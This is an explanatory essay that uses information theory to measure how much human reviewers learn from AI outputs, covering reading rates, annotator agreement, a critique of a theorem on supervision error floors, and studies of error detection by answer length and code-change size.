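# How much human reviewers can learn from AI outputs, and whether restricting the output format helps

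## What does it mean to measure human review in bits?

In human review of AI, a person judges an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. This person, called the reviewer or overseer, reads the output and gives a verdict, which may be an accept-or-reject decision, a rating, a preference between two drafts, or a written comment. The verdict should track some target property of the output, such as whether it contains a serious error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard on which every regulatory regime relies, and its examples include Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act.

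Information theory offers a way to measure how much we can learn from a verdict. Ralph Hartley and Claude Shannon developed it in the first half of the twentieth century for electronic communication, and medical researchers later applied it to diagnostic tests. According to *Fifty years of Shannon information theory*, Good and Card appear to have been the first to do so, in 1971. They treated patient and doctor as the two ends of a communication channel. The same model fits an AI output and its reviewer. The output has a condition that nobody can see directly, and the reviewer gives a verdict on it based on the visible signs.

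### A risk score and a 20-page report

Suppose a police officer uses a software tool that estimates a person's chance of reoffending at 70%. The officer cannot redo the calculation but does not need to, because researchers have tested the tool on past cases and the force knows roughly how often it errs. The officer's job is to add information the tool did not have, such as that the person moved in with a steady older brother last week, and then decide.

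Now suppose the officer receives a 20-page assessment of the same person, written by a general-purpose language model from the case file. It summarises interviews, weighs them and recommends a course of action. If it contains a serious error, the error might be a misdated arrest on page 4, a witness who does not appear in the case file, or an inference on page 17 that does not follow.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, base an argument about policing on this contrast. They argue that oversight of a narrow tool works because the human and the machine do different jobs. A general-purpose model takes over the analysis, so to find an error, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out again. Reviewers who can do that didn't need the model, while the rest are taking its prose on trust. On the legal side, *Data Governance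 for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly observes that every oversight model it compares was designed for a classifier whose output a human receives.

Relins and Birks base their argument on the nature of the tools, in a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed. Their dilemma is also too strong, but explaining why requires a definition of how much a reviewer can find out.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

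If an event had probability p, its surprisal is −log₂ p bits. A fair coin landing heads comes to 1 bit, an event with probability 1/8 comes to 3 bits, and a certainty comes to nothing. Entropy is the average surprisal of an uncertain quantity Z over all the values it might take:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

*A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) gives the example of a patient who has one of four diseases, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and their probability-weighted average is 1.75 bits. A doctor who asked yes/no questions, starting with the most likely disease, would need 1.75 questions on average to identify the disease.

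Mutual information is the expected drop in that uncertainty on learning something else. If D is a test result, or a reviewer's verdict, then

I(Z;D) = H(Z) − H(Z|D)

where H(Z|D) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, for someone who knows D. Benish's patient takes a hypothetical test with three possible results, which removes 0.345 of the 1.75 bits. A perfect test would remove all of them.

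The figure depends on how common each disease is, so the same test yields more information in one population than in another. Channel capacity removes this dependence. It is the largest mutual information that the test could deliver under any mix of diseases:

C = max I(Z;D), over all distributions p(z)

One more result matters here, the data-processing inequality. Suppose a reviewer learns about the target property Z only by reading the text X, and bases the verdict D on nothing else. Then

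I(Z;D) ≤ I(Z;X)

Rereading, highlighting or summarising a text cannot leave the reviewer with more information about Z than the text contained. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) applies the inequality to the common machine learning practice of training on transformed copies of existing data. The copies may well help a learner, but they add no evidence about the world.

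### Four quantities that people confuse

The length of an output is the number of words a reviewer has to read. Its entropy, H(X), is how uncertain a reader who knew the AI's habits would be about the wording before reading it. A long text can have very little entropy. If an AI fills in the same 20-page template every time and varies only the recommendation, choosing among four equally likely ones, each report has 2 bits of entropy. Half a page of random passwords has far more. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) uses configuration files of roughly this kind as an example of data with a lot of randomness and almost nothing to learn. An output chosen from eight permitted answers can have at most 3 bits of entropy, but that limit alone doesn't determine how easily a reviewer could spot a wrong answer.

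The amount of information the reviewer takes in is another separate quantity. If M is whatever the reviewer has in mind after reading, I(X;M) measures how much information from the text X reached them. Experiments can estimate the rate at which this happens. I(X;M) can be large even when the reviewer learns nothing relevant to the review. For example, they might remember the layout, an anecdote and the confident tone but miss a wrong date.

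The safeguard depends on I(Z;D), the information that the verdict carries about the target property. Divided by the time the reviewer spends, it gives the review bandwidth. If the text is the reviewer's only source, these steps form a chain from Z to X to M to D, and the data-processing inequality applies at each link:

I(Z;D) ≤ I(Z;M) ≤ I(Z;X) ≤ H(Z)

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025), a theoretical preprint on training models from human feedback, similarly divides the human part of the chain into forming a judgement and then expressing it. The information that gets through is at most the smaller of the two stages' capacities, and usually less, because conditions that suit one stage may not suit the other. A careful expert who may only tick "accept" or "reject" conveys at most one bit, but a developer needs ten bits to identify which of 1,024 equally suspect sentences is wrong. Replacing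 the tick-box with a long comment form would help that expert, but not a colleague who skimmed the text and had little judgement to express.

### A reviewer who catches 60% of faults

For a yes/no verdict the calculation is short. Hughes, Kopetzky and McRoberts (2020), in *Mutual Information as a Performance Measure for Binary Predictors*, whose own subject is the prediction of crop disease, carry it out from three numbers. Translated to review, these are the share of outputs that are faulty, the catch rate (the share of faulty outputs the reviewer rejects) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound outputs the reviewer wrongly rejects). Let them be 20%, 60% and 10%. Out of 1,000 outputs:

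| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Before the verdict, the uncertainty about whether an output is faulty is

H(Z) = 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.464 + 0.258 = 0.722 bits

Among the 200 rejected outputs, 120 are faulty, which is 60%. The uncertainty there is

0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) = 0.971 bits

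Among the 800 accepted outputs, 80 are faulty, or 10%, which leaves

0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.469 bits

A rejection happens 20% of the time and an acceptance 80%, so the average remaining uncertainty is

H(Z|D) = 0.2 × 0.971 + 0.8 × 0.469 = 0.569 bits

and the verdict carries

I(Z;D) = 0.722 − 0.569 = 0.153 bits

That is about 0.15 of the 0.72 bits, a little over a fifth, from a reviewer whose record sounds tolerable.

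Oddly, a rejection raises the uncertainty from 0.722 bits to 0.971, because a 60% chance of a fault is closer to 50% than a 20% chance is. Benish therefore measures a single result by how far it shifts the probabilities (the relative entropy between the old ones and the new). By that measure, a rejection here provides 0.55 bits and an acceptance 0.05, and the weighted average is again 0.153.

The same reviewer's verdicts carry less information when faults are rare. If only 2% of outputs are faulty, a verdict provides 0.02 of the 0.14 bits needed to know whether an output is faulty, and only about 11% of rejections are correct. The reviewer's channel capacity, the most information a verdict can carry on average for any mix of faulty and sound outputs, is about 0.21 bits. It is reached when a little under half of the outputs are faulty.

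However, bits are a poor guide to how valuable a verdict is. As Benish points out, information theory takes no account of the meaning or value of what it measures. Learning that a patient with even odds of survival has died provides one bit, the same as learning the result of a coin toss. A verdict on typing errors can therefore score the same as a verdict on fatal dosage errors. The acceptance that provides only 0.05 bits also halves the chance of a fault, from 20% to 10%. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) prefers odds, partly for this reason. This reviewer accepts 90% of sound outputs and 40% of faulty ones, so each acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is sound by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, from 4:1 to 9:1. The multiplier depends only on the reviewer, provided the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to how the AI makes its own.

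Getting the three input numbers is harder than using them. To count a reviewer's misses, somebody has to know which outputs were faulty. Grosso and colleagues describe an equivalent problem in physics, where simulated data come with known answers but may not resemble real data. Similarly, errors that an experimenter plants in AI outputs may not resemble natural ones. The share of faulty outputs has to be measured on work that no reviewer has corrected yet. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives the example of a system that gets 67% of its tasks right and a corrector who catches 70% of the errors. The delivered work is then right 90% of the time, and a manager who sees only that work overrates the system's accuracy by 35%.

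### What a text determines and what a reader can extract

Shannon's measures assume a reader with unlimited computing power, so for some texts they badly overstate what a human reviewer can learn. Suppose an AI output gives a 600-digit number N, the product of two large primes, and claims that the smaller prime ends in 7. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so if the AI was guessing, the claim has a one in four chance of being true, and the uncertainty about it is 0.81 bits. Because N determines its factors, a reader with unlimited computing power could work out whether the claim is true. H(Z|X) is therefore zero, and by Shannon's measure the text carries the full 0.81 bits about its own correctness. But a human reviewer learns nothing about the claim from reading N, because nobody has published a way to factor such a number on ordinary computers in a reasonable time.

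Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, write the reader's limits into the definition. Let V be the set of prediction rules that a particular reader is able to apply. Each rule f takes a text x and assigns a probability f[x](z) to each possible value z of the target; given no text at all, written ∅, it makes a fixed guess. The uncertainty for this reader is the lowest average surprisal that any rule in the set can achieve, and usable information is the amount by which the text lowers it:

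H_V(Z|X) = min, over f in V, of the average of −log₂ f[x](z)

I_V(X→Z) = H_V(Z|∅) − H_V(Z|X)

(Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, because there may be no single rule that attains it.) When V contains every possible rule, the second formula gives Shannon's mutual information again. For a reviewer with an afternoon and a laptop, the best available rule for N is to ignore it and answer "one in four", so the uncertainty stays at 0.81 bits and the usable information is about zero.

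Processing can increase usable information, although by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which makes it far easier for a person to predict anything from it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the two facts are consistent because processing only makes existing information more usable. Suppose the AI prints the two prime factors beside N. They were already implicit in N, so the mutual information stays at 0.81 bits. But the reviewer can now have a computer multiply them, compare the product with N, and look at the last digit of the smaller one, so the usable information rises from zero to 0.81 bits. The format of an output could make oversight easier in this way without adding any evidence about the world.

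The dilemma in Relins and Birks also fails here, because the reviewer has checked an answer that the reviewer could never have derived. Checking an answer can take much less work than producing it, at least when the writer can supply something that serves the same purpose as the factors. In the police assessment, a page reference would be enough to check a misquoted interview, but it is hard to think of anything that would reveal the witness the model left out.

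Finzi and colleagues extend the idea to entropy. A secure pseudorandom generator can stretch a short random seed into a very long string of digits. The string's Shannon entropy is no larger than the seed's, but almost every digit looks random to any reader with realistic computing power, so how random a text is depends partly on who is reading it. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) also starts from the gap between delivered and usable information, and measures it by the number of verifications needed to close it.

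Nobody can write down the set V for a tired officer with forty minutes, so researchers have to infer what information was usable from the reviewer's verdicts. The definition also assumes that readers can ignore the text whenever ignoring it would serve them better, so usable information never falls below zero. Real readers cannot always do this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% suspicion that a report is faulty, and the report is faulty but so persuasive that reading it lowers the suspicion to 2%. The surprisal of the truth has risen from 2.3 bits to 5.6, so reading the report left the reviewer worse off.

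### A second source of information

The data-processing inequality limits only a reviewer who has nothing but the text. Reviewers can also open the case file, telephone a witness or look up a citation. Write E for what they find. The total information then splits into two parts:

I(Z;X,E) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;E|X)

Benish applies this rule to a patient who takes a second diagnostic test. The last term is the information the new test adds for a doctor who already has the old result. In human review, that term can make up nearly all the information. For example, an invented reference may look exactly like a genuine one, so reading the text doesn't help the reviewer tell which it is, but checking a library catalogue does so in a minute.

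Running a test adds information only in some cases. Executing a self-contained program makes information usable without adding any, because the code already determines the result. Sending a sample to a laboratory or querying a live database adds facts that were not in the text.

The officer with the risk score was working almost entirely from E. The score did not change, and the review was useful because of the news about the brother. With the 20-page assessment, the most useful E is the case file, which the model has already processed, and going back to it takes the hours that the force had hoped to save.

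## How much can a person take in, and how much of it reaches the verdict?

At 500 words a page, the 20-page police assessment is 10,000 words long, and an average adult needs about 42 minutes to read it once. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. They read fiction slightly faster, at 260, because its words are shorter. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words per minute, and the average falls to 183 when they read aloud.

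Brysbaert also found no evidence that people have several distinct reading speeds, other than one for reading a text and one for scanning it for something, so an officer who finishes the assessment in fifteen minutes has probably scanned it.

### Reading speed in bits

To convert words per minute into bits per second, we need the entropy of English. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. English is very predictable, so its letters carry less. After a "q", for example, the next letter is almost certainly a "u" and carries almost no information. In 1951 Shannon had people guess a text one letter at a time, and from their successes and failures he estimated about 1 bit per character. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives 1.0 to 1.5 bits as the normal range and cites information theorist Thomas Cover's estimate of 1.3.

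Take a report of 1,000 words at six characters a word, counting the space:

1,000 words × 6 characters × 1 bit = 6,000 bits

1,000 words ÷ 238 words per minute = 4.2 minutes, or 252 seconds

6,000 bits ÷ 252 seconds ≈ 24 bits per second

With Cover's 1.3 bits per letter, the report has 7,800 bits and the rate is 31 bits per second.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a higher range for reading, 28 to 45 bits per second, calculated from eye movements. The eye rests on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and covers seven to nine letters, and the paper counts each letter as one bit. At six characters a word, that range would mean reading 280 to 450 words per minute, which is faster than most of the adults in Brysbaert's data read. So 24 bits per second is the safer figure for reviewers. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026)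 cites a separate, lower estimate for text of about 18 bits per second.

Speech seems faster than reading only because researchers counted it differently. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) found in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* that speech in 17 languages carries about 39 bits per second. According to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research centre, a syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits depending on the language. Speakers of languages with more bits per syllable produce fewer syllables per second, so the information rate is nearly the same across languages.

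This calculation takes little account of context. "Protein" is a rare word, but it is unsurprising in a sentence about eating more fish. In *From "um" to "yeah"*, Bergey and DeDeo (2024) used a language model to estimate how predictable each word in recorded English conversations was, given up to 128 preceding tokens (words or parts of words). With context included, conversation carried about 4 bits per word and 13 bits per second. More than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit each.

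So by roughly the same measure, an average reader reads about twice as fast as people speak in conversation. But something other than the eyes may limit reading speed. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a study of reading and listening rates, cites evidence that people still understand recorded speech well at up to 275 words per minute. According to its title, the most efficient listening rate and the reading rate are "highly similar". If that is right, a better screen or a larger font won't help a reviewer much.

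### The 10 bits per second of human behaviour

The 24 bits per second measure how much text passes in front of a reader who is keeping up. They don't measure how much the reader retains. For that it helps to look at tasks where people have to prove what they took in. Zheng and Meister collected many of these and concluded that people process information at about 10 bits per second whatever they are doing. Four of their examples:

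| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits (record) | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Copying English text on a keyboard (advanced typist) | 10 characters at 1 bit each | 1 second | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded (record) | about 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a deck of cards (record) | about 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

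In each case they count only differences that matter to the task, so hitting a different key counts but hitting the same key a millisecond later does not. They think many of the figures are rough but probably right to within a factor of two.

According to Xie and Alanwar, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the 10-bit limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which accounts for most of the information a person handles. A reviewer's work is deliberate, so the limit would still apply. Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

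Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that all the measurements come from visible behaviour, so they don't show whether thought itself is faster. Jiang also notes that a few bits can bring a lot to mind when two people share a background. For example, a developer who fixed last week's mistake learns a lot from the message "Same mistake as last week".

None of these tasks is reviewing, which is a bigger problem. A typist can copy a false sentence perfectly without noticing the error. The records also belong to people who trained for years to memorise cards and digits. An ordinary reviewer who has spent four minutes on 6,000 bits of text could not come close to reproducing all of it, and nobody has measured how much of the relevant part they retain.

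### Surprising words take longer

Reading speed is an average over words that take very different amounts of time to read. According to a long-standing theory, the effort of processing a word grows with its surprisal, so a reader should spend more time on a word with a probability of 1/64 (6 bits) than on one with a probability of 1/2 (1 bit). This used to be difficult to test on ordinary text because researchers had no good way to estimate a word's probability from more than a few preceding words. Language models provide such estimates, and Bergey and DeDeo cite earlier studies in which the models' surprisal values correlated closely with reading times.

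Their own results concern speaking, where the pattern is similar. A word that takes 100 milliseconds longer than average to say has about half a bit more surprisal, and speakers tend to say "um", "uh" or "like" just before a surprising word. But surprisal accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how long words take to say.

For reaction times there is a cleaner number. In the main experiment of Lynn, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Human information processing in complex networks*, 177 people watched a row of five squares and pressed the keys that matched the squares lit in red. Each pattern could lead to a fixed set of next patterns, all equally likely, and some had more possible successors than others. Every additional bit of surprisal added 32 milliseconds to the reaction and raised the number of errors by 0.3%. (This was key-pressing, so the 32 milliseconds should not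 be applied to reading.)

In a further experiment every step had exactly the same surprisal, and people were still slower on some steps than others. Lynn and colleagues explain this by the participants' expectations, which were only approximately right. If P is the true set of probabilities and Q is what the person expects, then the average surprise the person experiences is

H(P) + D(P‖Q)

where H(P) is the entropy of the sequence and D(P‖Q), the relative entropy, is the penalty for expecting the wrong things. Suppose a term appears in half of all radiology reports. A radiologist expects it and gets 1 bit from it. A newcomer who gives it a probability of 1/16 gets 4 bits. The extra 3 bits teach the newcomer something about how radiologists write, but nothing about whether this report is right.

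Surprisal can help reviewers catch errors that are surprising, such as a dose of 500 tablets. But language models choose words that are likely in context, so a wrong date in an AI report will often be plausible, and the reader has no reason to slow down at it. Predictable words can also need care. Bergey and DeDeo give the example of a teacher about to tell a student that their grade is an "F", who may hesitate even though everyone can see the word coming, because being wrong would be serious. A good reviewer slows down at drug doses for the same reason, and surprisal doesn't capture that. It also misses effort that comes from grammar. "John threw the trash out" is harder to process than "John threw out the trash", even where the two are equally probable.

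### 6,000 bits in and at most 1 bit out

After four minutes with the 1,000-word report, the reviewer clicks "accept" or "reject". The click carries at most 1 bit, and only if the two verdicts are equally likely and always correct. The reviewer from the previous section, who catches 60% of faults with 10% false alarms, gives 0.153 bits per verdict when a fifth of outputs are faulty. Reading without a break, that reviewer gets through about 14 reports in an hour, so the review bandwidth is about 2.2 bits per hour. In the same hour, an advanced typist copying English text would produce 36,000 bits.

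Most of this drop is harmless. Zheng and Meister mention a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, reducing an image of 1.2 million bits to the 10 bits its users want. Likewise, most of the 6,000 bits in the report concern its wording. When a fifth of reports are faulty, finding out whether a particular report is faulty provides only 0.72 bits, so even a perfect reviewer would discard nearly everything. The harmful part of the loss is the difference between 0.72 and 0.153 bits.

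### What a preference is worth

Developers who train language models often ask people which of two answers is better. Suppose that each answer is equally likely to be the better one, and that two annotators who judge the same pairs agree 73% of the time. If each annotator is right with probability p and they err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

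The solution above one half is p = 0.84. The uncertainty that remains after seeing one such label is

0.84 × log₂(1/0.84) + 0.16 × log₂(1/0.16) ≈ 0.64 bits

so the label carries about 0.36 bits. The same calculation for other levels of agreement gives:

| Annotators agree | Each is right | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 72% | 0.15 |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 89% | 0.49 |
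| 90% | 95% | 0.70 |

More annotators help, but with diminishing returns. If three people who are each right 84% of the time vote, the majority is right 93% of the time and its decision carries 0.64 bits, which is less than twice the information in one person's decision for three times the work.

The table depends heavily on the independence assumption. Two annotators who always choose the longer answer agree 100% of the time, so the formula would assign each of them a full bit, even if length is unrelated to quality and their labels contain no information about which answer is better.

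It also matters whether all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that 46% of pairs are so easy that everybody gets them right, and everybody guesses at random on the other 54%. Annotators again agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), but now each is right only 73% of the time, and a label carries 0.16 bits. If annotators can also mark the pairs where they guessed, the developer knows which labels to trust, and the average rises to 0.46 bits, nearly three times as much.

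A preference also doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable, which a reviewer needs to know. An annotator who prefers the report with one invented witness to the report with three has labeled the pair correctly, but neither report should go to the police.

### Ratings, comments and edits

A five-point rating can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. It carries less if people give nearly everything a 3 or a 4, and less still if the same person would rate the same output differently on another day. No format can carry more than 1 bit about a yes/no property such as "contains a serious error", so the advantage of a rating there is that it can express doubt, as the tick-box for guesses does.

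The richer formats are useful when someone has to fix the output. Suppose the reviewer finds a wrong date in a report of 50 sentences. Marking the sentence adds at most log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, to the information in the rejection. Correcting the date adds at most 8.5 more bits, if it could have been any day of the year. An edit provides the rejection, the location and the correction at once, but the developer cannot always tell whether the reviewer was correcting a mistake or preferred a different wording.

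A comment can explain which it was. At the 4 bits per word that Bergey and DeDeo measured for conversation, a 30-word comment carries about 120 bits, although many of those only encode phrasing. An advanced typist needs 15 seconds to type it, plus the time needed to decide what to write. If the reviewer has found something, that is little extra time compared with four minutes of reading.

### Does human supervision put a floor under a model's errors?

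Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) argues in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* that collecting more labels does not fully make up for each one being weak. He claims that a model trained mainly on human signals will keep making some errors, however large it is and however much data it gets.

In his setup, each input X has a right answer Y\*. A person who sees the input gives a signal S, such as a label, a ranking or a demonstration. The model learns from X and S and never sees Y\*. He identifies three ways S can lose information about Y\*. People make random mistakes, they have systematic biases such as preferring confident prose, and they give the same label to answers that differ in ways the label doesn't record.

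His general theorem concerns excess error, which is how much worse a model does than the best available model, measured against the right answers. Among the models that fit the human signals as well as possible, the smallest excess error is γ. If the model learns about Y\* only through the human signals and training works perfectly, then with unlimited data its excess error is at least γ, which is greater than zero.

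But the theorem assumes that γ is greater than zero, which means that the models that best fit the human signals are never the models that best fit the truth. The proof shows that a well-trained model inherits any gap between the two, but not whether there is a gap, which is what most readers will want to know.

A model trained on human labels often doesn't learn the annotators' mistakes. Suppose annotators label reports as faulty or sound and get 16% wrong at random. For any kind of report that really is faulty, 84% of the labels will be "faulty", so the model that fits the labels best gives the right answer every time and is more accurate than any of the annotators. The model learns their mistakes only if those mistakes are systematic.

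### Versions of the claim with more content

Rodriguez Dominguez restates the claim in six mathematical frameworks, some of which go further than the general theorem. One, drawn from causal inference, covers the case where two different truths lead to exactly the same human signals. If annotators never open a library catalogue, and invented references look just like genuine ones, a model can't learn the difference from any number of their labels. If 20% of the references are invented, the best it can do is call them all genuine and be wrong about 20% of them.

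The version based on rate-distortion theory puts a number on the floor. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits from which somebody could reconstruct the right answers with an average error of D. Fewer errors require more bits. If the human signal carries only C bits about the right answer, then the data-processing inequality gives

R(D) ≤ I(Y\*;S) = C

and the error D cannot fall below the level where R(D) equals C. For a yes/no question with even odds, R(D) is 1 minus the entropy of an event with probability D. With the 0.36 bits of the preference label, the smallest possible error is 16%. This is the annotator's own error rate, as it should be. Somebody who has one label for one pair, and no other information, cannot do better than the person who wrote it.

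This version is more informative because researchers could estimate C, and because the floor follows from C without assuming a gap. Its weakness is that it leaves out X. A model sees the input as well as many labels on similar inputs, and those labels together can reveal a rule that no single label does. Asking several independent annotators about the same pair also raises C. The 16% is therefore a floor for one label on one pair, and a model trained on thousands of pairs can go below it if the annotators' mistakes are random.

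Another version seems to be wrong as stated. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. According to the theorem, if people's bias is larger for some ways of answering than for others, the model will always end up with a worse way of answering than it could have had. But if raters give every answer twice the score it deserves, their bias is larger for good answers than for bad ones, and the answer they rate highest is still the best one.

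### How tools and tests lift the floor

All of this applies only while people are the model's only source of information about the right answers. If training also uses a signal A from elsewhere, such as running a program or searching a database, A adds whatever information about the right answers the first source lacked, which is I(Y\*;A|S). If that amount is positive, C goes up and the floor in the rate-distortion version comes down. If the tool settles everything the labels left open, the floor disappears. For example, a library catalogue can settle whether a reference was invented. According to Rodriguez Dominguez, a second model's opinion is less useful, because it can smooth out random mistakes in the labels but adds no fundamentally new information about the right answers.

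His experiments fit this idea but provide little evidence for the floor. In one set, which used real human preferences, he trained three small models to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. He trained them first on human labels alone, then with an added signal based on the probability a small language model assigned to each answer. The three were right on 40% to 44% of unseen pairs with human labels alone and 44% to 47% with the best mixture of the two, when guessing at random would have given 50%. Reversing the predictions would have made them more accurate, so something other than a shortage of information must have gone wrong.

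More data also helped: with human labels alone, the largest model's accuracy rose from 35% with 2,000 training pairs to 46% with 16,000. He writes that the mixture matches or beats human labels at every size, but his figures put it slightly behind at 8,000 pairs for all three models. The test measured what people preferred, so it could not show whether they preferred the wrong things.

The experiment on school mathematics problems has clearer results. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution, and the scorer that stood for human supervision picked the correct one 70% of the time. A second signal recorded whether the solution's final answer matched the answer key. Accuracy rose to 98% when the two signals had equal weight, and to 100% when the second had three quarters of the weight. Because the second signal came from the answer key, this improvement only confirms that an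 answer key helps with marking.

In one programming experiment, adding test results to a style score did not improve accuracy. A model that scored programs by their style picked the working program 48% of the time, while choosing the program that passed its tests was right 100% of the time. Averaging the two scores still gave 48%. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to the way he rescaled the scores before averaging them, which cancelled the effect of the tests.

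### Why reviewers differ from learners

These results are about models that learn from many human signals, whereas a reviewer judges one output at a time, but some of the reasoning carries over. If a reviewer cannot tell invented references from real ones, their verdicts will not distinguish them, and no later processing of the verdicts can recover that information.

A model that learns from thousands of labels can average out random mistakes, but a reviewer's verdict takes effect as soon as it is given. If a tired reviewer misses a wrong dose in one report, the patient is at risk even if the same reviewer would have caught it on most other days. Consistent biases do more harm to a model, because it learns them in training and they affect every output.

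Reviewers also have options that the theorem rules out. They can ask the AI a question, open the case file or refuse to decide. They can use the same tools as the learner, and a failed test can block an output before anybody reads it. But when a person has to interpret the result, they still have to read the tool's report, at 238 words per minute.

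## Do length and density change how many errors reviewers catch?

A report half as long takes half the time to read, but that doesn't help if its errors are harder to spot. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared error detection across several lengths of very short text. They gave 24 professionals 15 questions adapted from the Watson-Glaser reasoning test. Each came with an answer from ChatGPT (running GPT-5), and participants had to say whether it was correct.

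One question, for example, was whether the statement that free speech is an important right in modern society depends on the assumption that free speech was less important to democracy in the past. Participants saw ChatGPT's answer of "no", with step-by-step reasoning that only the present matters here.

Eight of the answers were sound. In the other seven, the researchers planted an error in the conclusion but left the reasoning unchanged. Participants could therefore catch the error without looking anything up, by noticing that the conclusion did not follow from the reasoning.

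The answers ran from 42 to 150 words. Friedman and colleagues sorted them into thirds by length and estimated how often participants rejected each kind, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers rejected | 24.5% (13–42%) | 54.2% (36–71%) | 30.7% (17–49%) |
| Sound answers rejected | 28.5% (15–47%) | 18.9% (12–28%) | 20.5% (7–46%) |

With short answers, participants rejected sound answers slightly more often than faulty ones, so their verdicts were close to worthless.

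To convert the table to bits, suppose that half of the answers are faulty, which is close to the seven in 15 of the experiment. Write h(p) for the entropy of a yes/no event with probability p. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so we can also calculate it as the uncertainty about the verdict minus what remains once we know whether the answer is faulty. For medium-length answers, participants would reject 36.55% overall, the average of 54.2% and 18.9%, and

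I(Z;D) = h(0.3655) − ½ × [h(0.542) + h(0.189)] = 0.947 − 0.847 = 0.100 bits

The same calculation gives 0.0015 bits for short answers and 0.010 bits for long ones. Even at medium length, the best of the three, the verdict provides only a tenth of the 1 bit needed to know whether the answer is faulty. If a participant accepts a medium-length answer, the chance that it is faulty drops from 50% to 36%. For a long answer it drops to 47%, and for a short one it rises to 51%.

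### Was it the length?

The data are too limited to support Friedman and colleagues' suggestion that medium-length answers may be a "sweet spot", with enough structure to engage readers but not enough text to overwhelm them.

The intervals are wide. If participants actually rejected 36% of faulty medium-length answers and 28% of sound ones, which are the unfavourable ends of the two intervals, the information would fall from 0.100 bits to 0.006. If the estimates are independent, the difference in catch rate between medium and short answers is about 2.3 standard errors, which would usually count as statistically significant. The difference between medium and long answers is about 1.8, which would not. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the statistical model allowed for some questions being harder than others but apparently not for some participants being more suspicious.

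A bigger problem is that the researchers grouped ChatGPT's answers by length after it produced them, rather than writing each answer at three lengths, so each question appeared at only one length. With seven faulty answers in three groups, each group had two or three. If one medium-length answer contained an especially obvious contradiction, the catch rate for that length would rise for a reason unrelated to length.

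The experiment used too few different faulty answers, and adding participants would not fix that. It had about 56 judgements of faulty answers at each length, close to the roughly 65 independent judgements needed to reliably detect a difference between catch rates of 54% and 31%. Friedman and colleagues themselves propose a better design, with versions of 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information.

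At 238 words per minute, the longest answer takes 38 seconds to read. That is unlikely to overwhelm people who read reports for a living, and the experiment provides little evidence about the 20-page police assessment, which is 67 times longer.

### Large and small code changes

Programmers review much longer texts and keep records of what went wrong afterwards. A developer proposes a change to one or more files, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the program. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 changes, each involving at least two files, from 182 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub.

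Nobody knows how many bugs the reviewers overlooked, so Rahman and colleagues counted a file as having a missed bug if the next change to it was a bug fix. By this measure, reviewers missed bugs in more than 60% of files when a change contained two or three files, 35% when it contained ten, and more than 59% when it contained 20 or more.

This result doesn't measure the share of bugs that reviewers catch, although it resembles Friedman's sweet spot on a larger scale. The sample contains only files that somebody changed again, so the 60% is not a share of all reviewed files. The measure also doesn't account for how many bugs each change had before review. A two-file change may often be a hurried repair to troublesome code that soon needs fixing again. Size is also only weakly related to missed bugs, with an association of 0.095 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The dip at ten files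 could come from a few projects that make many routine changes of that size.

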